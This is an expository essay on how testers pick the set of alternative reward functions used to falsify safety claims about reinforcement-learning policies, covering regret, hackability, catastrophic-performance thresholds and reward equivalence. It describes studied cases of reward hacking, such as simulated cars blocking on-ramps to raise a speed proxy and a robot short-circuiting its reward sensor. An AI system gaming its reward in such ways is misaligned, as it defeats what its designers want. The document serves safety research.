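# Choosing which alternative reward functions count when testing a safety claim

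## Safety claims, reward functions and counterexamples

A safety claim about a learned policy is a statement that a system following the policy will act acceptably by some person's standards. A policy is a rule that determines the system's action, or the probability of each available action, in each situation. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, usually model the person's standards as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or transition. Nobody knows the right numbers exactly, so one way to test a safety claim is to look for another reward function that the person might hold and under which the policy does badly. The value of this test depends on which reward functions the tester is willing to consider.

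Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from the street to a back door. It can cross the lawn, take a paved path past the bedroom windows, or go the long way round. Its makers trained it to be quick and to spare the grass, and it has learned to take the path. Nobody has asked the people indoors whether they mind a robot with a camera passing their bedrooms, and whether the route is acceptable depends on their answer.

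### Policies, return and regret

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment (where the robot stands, whether it still has the parcel), an action is a move the system can make, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The system collects reward at every step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a system that earns a single reward of 1 when it reaches its goal. With γ = 0.99, getting there in 15 steps is worth 0.86, and getting there in 17 steps 0.84. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a run never ends.

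A policy's return is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it collects. (Usage varies: many authors keep "return" for a single run and call the expected sum the policy's value.) The return has one ingredient that comes from the policy and its surroundings and another that comes from the person. Let Pₜ(s, a) be the probability that the system is in state s and takes action a at step t. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted total of these probabilities:

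d(s, a) = P₀(s, a) + γ P₁(s, a) + γ² P₂(s, a) + …

It records how often the policy visits s and takes a there, with later visits counting less. Now, the expected reward at step t is the sum of Pₜ(s, a) R(s, a) over all pairs of state and action. Discount each step's figure, add up the steps, gather the terms that belong to the same pair, and the return comes out as

J(π, R) = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a).

For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward function. Adding two reward functions adds their returns, and doubling a reward function doubles the return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls the occupancy measure "visit counts", gives a toy example. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its policy is the list of rooms it cleans. If the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen earns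 4. If every room is worth 1, it earns 2. Under the sum of those two reward functions, the rooms are worth 2, 3 and 4, and it earns 6.

The occupancy measure d does not depend on the reward function R, so a tester can compute it once and then score the policy against any number of reward functions with one weighted sum each.

A return of 4 means little unless we know the highest return possible. Under a given reward function, regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy under test.

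Regret(π, R) = (max over π′ of J(π′, R)) − J(π, R)

If the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3, the best policy cleans all three and earns 6. The robot that skips the bedroom, which is worth 2, earns 4 and so has a regret of 2. As long as the owner gives no room a negative value, this robot's regret equals the value of the bedroom. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret to raw return because it counts against a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same reward. If a householder dislikes all three of the delivery robot's routes equally, every policy earns a poor return, but the policy that takes the path has zero regret because no other policy does better.

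Regret takes more computation than return because each new reward function requires solving for a new best policy. Doubling every number in R also doubles the regret, so a limit on regret is meaningless until the scale of R is fixed.

### Falsification

Engineers who test aircraft and cars use the term "falsification" for the search for one case that breaks a claim. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the standard form in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The tester starts with a fixed system and a written safety property, such as two aircraft never coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The tester then varies the disturbances in a simulator until some sequence of them violates the property. That sequence is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim. The method particularly suits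 learned controllers. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues note in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that training generally doesn't guarantee that the controller will always behave as intended, and that a tester can run the simulations without knowing how the controller works inside.

A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence of safety than a proof. Formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning about a model of the system, can establish that no failure exists, but it scales badly, and Elimelech and colleagues describe it as limited to relatively simple systems or systems under special constraints. Sampling can only build confidence. When N independent runs contain no failure, Corso and colleagues use the bound 2·exp(−2Np²) to judge whether the true failure rate could still be p or more. To rule out a rate of one in a hundred at the 5 per cent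 level, the bound requires about 18,400 runs without a failure. The bound is loose, and a direct calculation shows that 299 are enough, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. Both figures apply only to runs drawn from the distribution of disturbances that the tester assumed.

When a tester searches over reward functions, the policy and its environment stay fixed while the standard for judging the policy varies. The frequency of disturbances such as gusts of wind can be measured, but a probability distribution over reward functions has to be supplied by the tester. Without one, finding no failures across ten thousand reward functions can't be interpreted as a failure rate.

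A counterexample is easy to check. It consists of a reward function and one rival policy whose return under that reward beats the tested policy's by more than the permitted amount. The rival need not be the best policy. Regan and Boutilier call such a reward the "witness", or the adversarial reward function. They describe the candidate rewards by a set of linear constraints. Because return is linear in the reward, the worst regret lies at a corner of that set. An exact program can find it, but needs a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action. They also try a faster version that relaxes those variables. The reward it produces still satisfies the constraints, so the regret under that reward is genuine, but another reward in the set may give greater regret. The faster version can therefore only refute a safety claim, while the exact program can also prove one if the problem is small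 enough to run it on.

### The claim and its reward class

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, give the natural starting point for writing a safety claim down. They set out to design a kind of driving test for robots, and needed a definition of passing. A policy π is ε-value aligned with a person whose reward function is R if, from every state s,

(best return obtainable from s under R) − (return of π from s under R) ≤ ε.

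When ε = 0, the alignment is exact. ε-value alignment must hold in every state, so it is stricter than a limit on regret from the usual starting points. A policy that would act badly in a state it never enters can meet the regret limit but fail ε-value alignment.

The definition has a single R in it, and Brown and colleagues treat that R as the ground truth. They recognise that many people hold their values only implicitly, and can answer questions about what they prefer without being able to write the function out. A tester in that position has an estimate of R, the learned reward, and a collection of alternative rewards, any of which might be the true one. The claim then has to range over a set:

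for every reward R in class C, the regret of π under R is at most ε.

C is the reward class. A counterexample is a reward in C under which the regret exceeds ε. (Testers who care about rarely visited states can put the every-state condition in place of regret, and nothing else changes.)

C is as much a part of the claim as ε is. For the earlier robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen, with ε set at 1, the claim is true if C contains only rewards that give no room a negative value and the bedroom at most 1. If C lets the bedroom be worth 2, the claim is false, even though the policy and the house are the same. Restrictions that seem to be only for convenience matter too. Skalse and colleagues allow only non-negative rewards in this example, and under every one of those a robot that cleans all three rooms has zero regret. This excludes the reward function of an owner who wants no machine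 in the bedroom, because it gives that room a negative value.

A safety claim that covers a larger class of reward functions is stronger, because the worst case over a larger set cannot be milder. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar fact in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. They look for policies that minimize the worst regret over a finite set of candidate models, which may differ in their rewards and transition probabilities. Adding a model to the set can never reduce that minimum. They also prove that finding even one such policy is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works in all cases. Testing a given policy against a finite list of rewards is easier, because the tester can solve for the best policy under each reward in turn, so the difficulty lies in drawing up the list.

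Regan and Boutilier name three possible sources for the limits of C: bounds that a user or an expert states in advance, answers to questions, and observations of what the user does. They take the resulting class as given and compute from it. A safety test should not take the class as given, because two testers who agree completely about the policy's behaviour can still reach opposite verdicts if they start from different classes.

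### Two jobs for a human reward

So far, testers have used the human reward to judge the policy, but engineers also use human reward functions to predict behaviour. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) study an autonomous car trying to change lanes near a human driver. The car's controller models the driver as maximising a reward function learned from data, and uses it to predict whether the driver will make room. If the driver's true reward differs a little from the learned one, the driver may take a slightly different path and the cars may collide. The test searches over rewards near the learned one, much as before, but judges the outcome by the car's own objective, which includes avoiding collisions, rather than by the driver's reward.

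The delivery robot could need both kinds. A resident's reward function determines whether rolling past the windows is acceptable, while a reward function for a neighbour walking a dog would help to predict whether the neighbour steps aside on the path. The two uses need different evidence because people do not always act on what they want. An alternative reward is credible for prediction if somebody might act on it, and for judgement if somebody might, on reflection, want the world to go that way. Sadigh and colleagues estimate the error in the learned reward by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer, and remark that these stated preferences may differ from the reward a person would optimise in practice. They accept the answers as a reasonable estimate for their purpose, but the difference is harder to dismiss in a claim about acceptability.

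Demonstrations are one of the two main kinds of data used to learn reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses them to find a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been a good choice. Sadigh and colleagues, for instance, write the driver's reward as a weighted sum of five features, such as speed and distance to other cars. They assume that people favour trajectories with higher reward, and choose the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

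In learning from comparisons, a person sees two trajectories and picks the one they think is better. Each choice is evidence that the chosen trajectory has the higher true reward, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices.

### A class too wide, a class too narrow

A tester can make C too large or too small. If C includes every reward function, practically any policy will do badly under at least one of them, and there are proofs of this. Sadigh and colleagues similarly observe that a tester can typically make their cars fail by allowing a large enough deviation from the learned reward. For the delivery robot, a tester could always imagine a householder who wants parcels left in the flower bed. This is a vacuous counterexample because a tester can build one like it against almost any policy, so it gives no information about this one. Engineers who receive many vacuous counterexamples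 soon stop reading them.

Now suppose C contains only rewards that trade speed against damage to the grass, and none of them gives any weight to the bedroom windows. The robot on the paved path passes the test however long the search runs, but the residents complain in the first week. Making the class too narrow is more dangerous than making it too wide, because the test results show no sign of the mistake. A class that is too wide produces many silly failures, which somebody will notice.

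A sensible first step is for the tester to merge reward functions that rank all policies alike, so that the same alternative is not counted more than once. Next, the tester drops reward functions that fit badly with what the person has done or said. This evidence seldom leaves only one, so the tester also has to set how far an alternative may lie from the learned reward, and use prior knowledge of what people tend to want to judge which of the remaining alternatives are credible. Because all these steps narrow the class, the tester also needs to check for missing alternatives that cover concerns, such as privacy, for which the learned reward has no term. The tester then searches the class for a reward function that breaks the claim, and decides whether any counterexample is due to a fault in this policy or would have broken the claim for almost any other policy.

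## Why some reward always makes a policy fail

Suppose the delivery robot's tester includes every reward function with values between 0 and 1 in the reward class. For each parcel, the robot can cross the lawn, take the path or go the long way round, and it always takes the path. Under a reward function that gives 1 to the lawn and 0 to the other routes, the best policy earns 1 per parcel and the robot earns 0. Its regret is therefore 1, the maximum on this scale. A robot that always crossed the lawn would do no better, because the tester could choose a reward function that gives the 1 to the path instead.

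A robot that picks its route at random does slightly better. If it takes each of the three routes with probability 1/3, it earns 1/3 on average under any reward function that gives 1 to a single route and 0 to the others, so its regret is 2/3. No policy can guarantee a lower regret, because three probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all exceed 1/3. The tester can always reward only the least likely route, which makes the regret at least 2/3.

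With n outcomes, the same reasoning gives a regret of at least 1 − 1/n. Uniform random choice achieves this bound. If the best outcome is worth m, the average over all n outcomes is at least m/n, so the regret is at most m − m/n, which never exceeds 1 − 1/n. The bound is 0.9 for ten outcomes and 0.999 for a thousand. Against an unrestricted class, a designer therefore can't do better than ignoring everything known about the residents and choosing at random, and with many options the worst-case regret of that choice is close to the maximum.

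*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, works through a repeated choice between two actions when the reward is uncertain. A policy that takes one action with probability x has a worst-case return of min{x, 1 − x}/(1 − γ). This is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it takes each action half the time, when it is 5 out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9.

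The argument also works for long sequences of decisions. Suppose n actions are available in every state. In each state, the tester gives a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes least often and 0 to every other action. The policy collects at most 1/n per step on average, while a policy that always takes the rewarded action collects 1. The regret is therefore at least (1 − 1/n)/(1 − γ). With three actions and γ = 0.99, that is about 67 out of a possible 100. The tester needs only a table of the policy's action probabilities, not a simulator or a search. Because this method works on any policy, the counterexamples it produces are vacuous.

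### Half of the maximal regret

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general theorem about agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The theorem assumes that the true reward function could be any function with values on an even grid from 0 to 1, and that the observed reward could differ from the true one in any way. Under these assumptions, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

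The proof pairs a reward function R with 1 − R, which swaps the values 0 and 1 in every state. At each step the two rewards add up to 1, so over t steps a policy's returns under R and 1 − R add up to t. Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns that any policy can get under R, and let J be the return under R of the policy being tested.

- Under R, the regret is M − J.
- Under 1 − R, the best possible return is t − m and the policy's own return is t − J, so the regret is J − m.

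The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the theorem. Discounting only changes t to 1/(1 − γ). In the setting of Everitt and colleagues, the agent adapts to the rewards it observes, so they also reverse the corruption in their proof. This leaves the observed rewards unchanged, so the agent can't tell the two cases apart. That step is unnecessary if the policy is already fixed when the test begins. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) restate the theorem for reward functions alone in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is faces the same problem.

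For the delivery robot, suppose R gives 1 to the lawn and 0 to the other two routes. The robot that takes the path has regret 1 under R and 0 under 1 − R. The robot that chooses at random has regret 2/3 under R and 1/3 under 1 − R. Each robot's two regrets add up to 1, as they must.

This bound is smaller than 1 − 1/n when there are more than two options, but in one respect it is worse for the tester. The reward function in the 1 − 1/n argument depends on the policy. Here, two reward functions are enough, and the tester can write both down before seeing any policy. If a class contains both R and its reversal, and ε is less than half of M − m, no policy can satisfy the safety claim. This happens in a class that includes one resident who wants the grass left alone and another who wants it trodden flat, however sensible the other members are.

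Regret depends on the units of reward. Proportional regret divides regret by M − m, so the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1, and adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a theorem of the same kind for this measure. Reversing the reward's sign turns a policy's score of p into 1 − p, so every policy scores at least 0.5 under either the original reward or the reversed one.

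Everitt and colleagues consider their theorem unsurprising. A robot that distrusts the shower reward might bake cakes instead, but an unrestricted class also includes the case where the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is genuine. If every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true reward, so nothing the robot has seen can guide its choice.

### Every policy is optimal under some reward

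A developer who receives such a counterexample could just as easily reply with a reward function under which the policy does well. Under the zero reward, which gives 0 to everything, all policies have the same return, so none has any regret. Brown and colleagues point out that the zero reward is therefore consistent with every policy.

Excluding the zero reward doesn't help much. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward function that gives 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other. The policy receives the maximum reward at every step, so it has zero regret from every starting state and meets even the strict standard of exact value alignment. For example, a robot that drives through the flower bed on every delivery is optimal under the reward function that rewards it for doing so. Skalse and colleagues give a version that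 also covers policies with some randomness: actions the policy sometimes takes are worth 0, and actions it never takes are worth −1.

Reversing this copying reward gives 1 for every action except the one the policy takes, which gets 0. The policy then receives no reward, while a policy that always takes a different action receives the maximum, so the regret is 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible. Every such policy is therefore optimal under one reward function and as bad as possible under another, and the tester can write down both without knowing what the system is for.

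### Any two different rewards disagree somewhere

Perhaps a tester could ask for something milder, such as a conflict between the learned reward and an alternative. Skalse and colleagues study conflicts of this kind, with a "proxy" (the reward function that the designers optimise, such as a learned reward) on one side and the true reward on the other. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

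J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂).

Moving from π to π′ would then look like an improvement under R₁ but be a loss under R₂. A pair can never be hackable if both reward functions rank all the policies alike, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. They prove that every other pair is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies.

The reason is that return is linear in the occupancy measure. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the entries of its occupancy measure. The points with a given return under R₁ form a hyperplane, as do those with a given return under R₂. If the hyperplanes are not parallel, some direction raises the return under R₁ and lowers it under R₂. If they are parallel but the returns rise in opposite directions, every step that raises one return lowers the other. Policies that may randomise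 fill a solid region of this space, so a small step in such a direction from a point inside the region leads to another policy.

The robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen is a good test case because its policy is at first a list of rooms to clean, and there are only eight possible lists. In this example, the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned.

- If the learned reward leaves out the kitchen and values the rooms at 1, 1 and 0, no two lists come out in opposite orders, and the pair is unhackable.
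- If it leaves out the bedroom as well, conflict appears. The attic alone now scores 1 against 0 for the bedroom and kitchen together, but the true values are 1 and 2.

Rounding has similar effects. A learned reward of 1 for every room is safe in this sense when the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. It stops being safe if the kitchen is truly worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns a learned reward of 2 and cleaning the kitchen earns 1, while their true values are 2.5 and 3.

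The case in which the learned reward omits only the kitchen is no longer harmless if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room each day. One policy cleans the attic every day. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of the days. Their learned rewards are 1 and 0.5, and their true rewards are 1 and 1.5. The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. They agreed earlier only because the robot had to clean a room either every day or never.

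Skalse and colleagues show that, for any finite set of policies with at least two different occupancy measures, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that ranks the policies differently but never reverses a pair. For example, the partner may turn a strict preference into a tie. The theorem still applies in full under other natural restrictions, such as keeping only nearly deterministic policies, or only those within ε of the best return on the grounds that good training would not produce the rest. Both of these sets still contain a solid region, however small.

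A conflict between an alternative reward and the learned reward is not by itself evidence against a policy, because over stochastic policies, every non-trivial alternative that ranks policies differently conflicts with the learned reward somewhere. The conflict may involve two policies that nobody would deploy, and the loss may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest counting a conflict only when the true returns differ by more than some ε. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice.

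Restricting the policies does not fix the regret test either. Even if we compare only the three policies that always take the same route, the robot on the path has a regret of 1 under the reward that favours the lawn. Restricting the rewards helps, because once we rule out negative values, the robot that cleans all three rooms passes because of its behaviour.

### Falling below a reference policy

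Regret may be the wrong standard, because a policy can do a great deal of good and still have high regret. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less demanding standard. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, which might be typical human behaviour or the system before further training. If that happens, the designers might have done better to keep the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same threshold and notes that it is less strict than the definition of hackability above.

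One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block motorway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. The table gives the true reward in this and four other environments, with traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

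| Environment | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (glucose) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Using the base policy as the threshold separates the cases well. In the insulin simulation, the base policy scores about 29,000 below the policy trained on the true reward, so a strict limit on regret would fail both the base policy and the disastrous one. A comparison with the base policy fails only the disastrous one. But the experimenters fixed a single true reward for each environment in advance. (For the chatbot, they used a larger and more robust reward model in place of the true reward.) The reward class therefore had only one member, so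 the question of vacuity could not arise.

It arises as soon as the tester may choose the reward. Write d_base and d_π for the occupancy measures of the base policy and the policy under test, and take the reward function

R(s, a) = d_base(s, a) − d_π(s, a).

It is positive where the base policy goes more often and negative where the tested policy does. Because return is the sum of occupancy times reward, the base policy's lead under this R is

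J(π_base, R) − J(π, R) = Σ (d_base(s, a) − d_π(s, a))².

If a policy's occupancy measure differs from the base policy's, the policy has a lower return than the base policy under some reward. One such reward is the base policy's occupancy measure minus the other policy's. Under this reward, the base policy's return is higher by the sum of the squared differences between the two measures, which is positive because the measures differ.

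Suppose that a courier always walked along the path before the robot arrived, and that the considerate robot under test always goes the long way round. In the order lawn, path, long way, the courier's occupancy is (0, 1, 0), the robot's is (0, 0, 1), and the reward is (0, 1, −1). The courier earns 1 and the robot −1. A householder with this reward function wants deliveries to go past the bedroom and resents it when they go the long way. A robot that follows the courier's route nine times out of ten and otherwise goes the long way earns 0.8 under the same reward. It falls only 0.2 short of the courier, but still fails a test that requires it to do at least as well.

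Only a policy with exactly the courier's occupancy measure passes under every reward function, including those of residents who dislike the courier. With unrestricted rewards, the test therefore only checks whether the robot behaves differently from the courier, which the tester could have checked without any reward functions.

### Baseline and orthogonal value

Comparing a policy with a single reference policy also doesn't distinguish minor harm from catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. The outcome is worse than if nobody had deployed the robot, but it is hardly catastrophic. The paper proposes a definition that uses two reference values.

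Baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and the world carries on as it would have done. Performance below this is detrimental. Orthogonal value is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward function and has the simplest possible distribution, where simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes it. With V∅ for baseline value and V⊥ for orthogonal value, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

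V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

η measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far performance has dropped from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. The definition makes sense only when the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect that it usually is, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and an agent that lowers performance to the orthogonal value has in effect undone that work.

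They calculate both values for a grid of 48 by 48 cells whose edges wrap around. The designer has a favourite cell and a least favourite cell, each equally likely to be anywhere, and reward is highest near the favourite and lowest near the least favourite. Past human effort has brought the world close to the favourite cell, and without an agent it tends to drift closer. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the expected improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to the designer's tastes is as likely to pass near the least favourite cell as the favourite one. An agent design with an expected return of 7 is therefore detrimental, but its return is only a tenth of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. At η = 0.5 the threshold is 3.9.

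The grid is too abstract for a catastrophe in it to be recognisable, so the paper also uses an example from the building game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time on a city. The orthogonal trajectory might fill the world with random blocks, a distribution that a dozen characters of Python can describe. So short a program seems very unlikely to describe a handsome park, and equally unlikely to describe the city of giant spiders that this particular player would most detest. Orthogonal value is therefore terrible but still far better than the worst case.

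Marklund and colleagues reject three alternatives for reasons that are relevant to any safety test. Regret does not separate harmful policies from beneficial ones that could have been better. The worst possible return is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, but they are concerned with agents that do damage as a by-product of pursuing something else. Comparing against a single reference policy does not distinguish slightly worse policies from far worse ones, and the reference may be so good that doing worse than it causes no harm.

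These are good reasons, and the scale is better for reporting how bad a failure is. But it still allows vacuous counterexamples if a tester applies it to one freely chosen reward at a time. For the householder who wants deliveries to pass the bedroom, the courier's route is the baseline and earns 1. If the orthogonal trajectory picks each route with equal probability, it earns (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0. The considerate robot has done nothing except keep away from the windows, but it earns −1. This is below even the orthogonal value, so its performance is η-catastrophic for every η up to 1.

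For almost any policy, some reward function makes it η-catastrophic, whatever the value of η. Let b, o and p be the occupancy measures of the baseline trajectory, the orthogonal trajectory and the tested policy, counting only states because the baseline has no agent to take actions. The threshold corresponds to the blend q = ηo + (1 − η)b. The tester needs a reward function under which b earns more than o, so that the definition applies, and q earns at least as much as p. If q equals p, the policy sits on the threshold and fails anyway. Otherwise, scaling the differences b − o and q − p to length 1 and adding them gives a reward function that meets both conditions, unless the two differences point in exactly opposite directions. That happens only when p lies on the straight line through b and o, on the baseline's side of q.

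Marklund and colleagues avoid this because their definition depends on someone having already decided which reward functions are likely. They average every value over a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the designer's uncertainty about the reward function, the starting state and how the world works, so they never judge an agent by one freely chosen reward. In the grid, the prior places the world near the favourite cell and not near the disliked one. If the prior put all its weight on the householder with the odd taste in delivery routes, the definition would produce the same absurd result for the considerate robot as before.

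### Restricting the rewards

A threshold measures how severe a failure is under a given reward function, but it cannot make that reward function credible. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar point about defining reward hacking. They observe that optimising −R lowers the true reward R, yet nobody would call this reward hacking, because −R was never a reasonable proxy for R. They conclude that a definition needs both a threshold and a separate condition on which pairs of rewards count.

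Their own condition is correlation. Over the states and actions that the base policy visits, the proxy and the true reward must have a correlation r greater than 0, although they may differ without limit where the base policy never goes. For a tester who holds the learned reward fixed, this defines a reward class, and over that class a policy can actually pass. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy also visits, then

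true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Both gains are improvements over the base policy in average reward per step (with later steps discounted), measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy has moved from the base policy's. For a policy that concentrates entirely on half of what the base policy does, in the same proportions, χ² is 1. If r = 0.8 and this policy's proxy gain is 1, its true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, so no reward function in the class puts it below the base policy. A tester who searched the whole class would find no failure, and that result would be informative.

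A restriction can also rule out some possibilities and still be too weak. After their theorem, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made certain states safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. This assumption excludes nothing if there are no safe states and q equals the total number of states, and it excludes all corruption if q = 0. They add further assumptions to make the task easier, including that the agent can never get trapped and that states with high reward are plentiful. Even so, they prove that agents that use standard probabilistic reasoning about the possible corruption can incur nearly the maximum regret.

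## Treating rewards that rank policies alike as one

Removing duplicates narrows a reward class without losing any preferences. Suppose one resident gives the delivery robot 0 points for crossing the lawn, 1 for the path and 2 for the long way, while another gives 10, 30 and 50. Each of the second resident's scores is 20 times the first resident's plus 10, so both residents would rank any two robots the same way, including robots that choose their route at random. A tester who lists the two reward functions as separate alternatives would test the same preferences twice.

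Duplicate reward functions, which rank policies in the same order, are hard to avoid. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) study classes that contain every reward function within some distance of a base reward. They prove that if such a class contains a reward function and everything close to it, it also contains a continuous range of duplicates of that function. This makes it misleading to count failures, because forty failures out of a hundred may all come from duplicates of one reward function. Duplicates can also slow the search for a worse failure. If a procedure estimates returns from a limited number of simulated runs, noise in the estimates can make it move between duplicates instead of finding reward functions that rank policies differently.

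### Scaling, redistribution and shaping

Three kinds of change to a reward function preserve its ranking of policies. Describing them requires a reward that can depend on the next state, so R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and so every policy's return, by the same positive number c.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose the robot leaves a rut one time in four when it crosses the lawn. One resident gives −4 for a rut and 0 for a clean crossing, while another gives −1 for every crossing. The expected reward for a crossing is −1 in both cases, and because return is an expected sum of rewards, every policy has the same return under both reward functions. Redistribution also covers any change to the reward for a transition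 that never happens.

Potential shaping uses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. The new reward is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Engineers use shaping to speed up training. A robot rewarded only on delivery gets no guidance until its first success, but adding a potential that rises towards the back door rewards it for getting closer. Extra rewards could change what the robot ends up doing, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that those based on a potential never change which policies are optimal. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards of other forms.

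The proof takes a few lines. Follow any run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first n steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. This is a telescoping sum, in which everything cancels except the two ends:

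γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows, so shaping changes the total reward of an endless run by −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking cannot change. Regret doesn't change either, because it is the difference between two returns and the shift cancels. The same argument works from any state, so shaping also doesn't change whether a policy meets the stricter requirement of value alignment in every state.

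*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common version of this result, the claim that going round a loop earns no shaping reward. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 in every state, each step earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, whether or not it is part of a loop. The discounted total of the shaping reward is 10 for every policy, so looping gives no policy an advantage.

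In an example where the potential varies, a system can go left to state L or right to state M. This first step earns nothing either way. The next step takes it to the end, with a reward of 1 from L or 0 from M. The potential is −5 at L, +5 at M, and 0 at every other state.

| Route and reward function | First step | Second step | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, original | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
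| Left, shaped | −4.5 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Right, original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, shaped | 4.5 | −5 | 0 |

Going left now earns 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 at first, and leaving L earns 1 + 5 = 6, so the return is still −4.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.9. Anyone who looked only at the first steps would think the shaped reward came from a person who strongly wanted the system to go right.

### When two rewards rank all policies alike

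Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution, in any order, can turn one into the other. A tester therefore needs to consider only these three changes. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions and the system can reach every state.

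We already know that the three changes preserve the ranking. For the converse, we also know that if R₁ and R₂ rank all policies alike, their hyperplanes of equal return are parallel and their returns rise in the same direction. So there are numbers c > 0 and k such that J(π, R₂) = c J(π, R₁) + k for every policy π. The difference D = R₂ − cR₁ then gives every policy the same return, k.

It remains to show what such a D looks like. Under D, all the actions available in a state must be equally good, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also proves, because otherwise some policy could raise its return by switching to a better action. Each state then has a value V(s) that is the same for every policy, and for every action

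V(s) = expected value of [D(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The expected value of D is therefore V(s) minus γ times the expected V(s′), which is also the expected value of the shaping term with potential −V. D can differ from that term only by redistribution, that is, in how it spreads reward over the next states.

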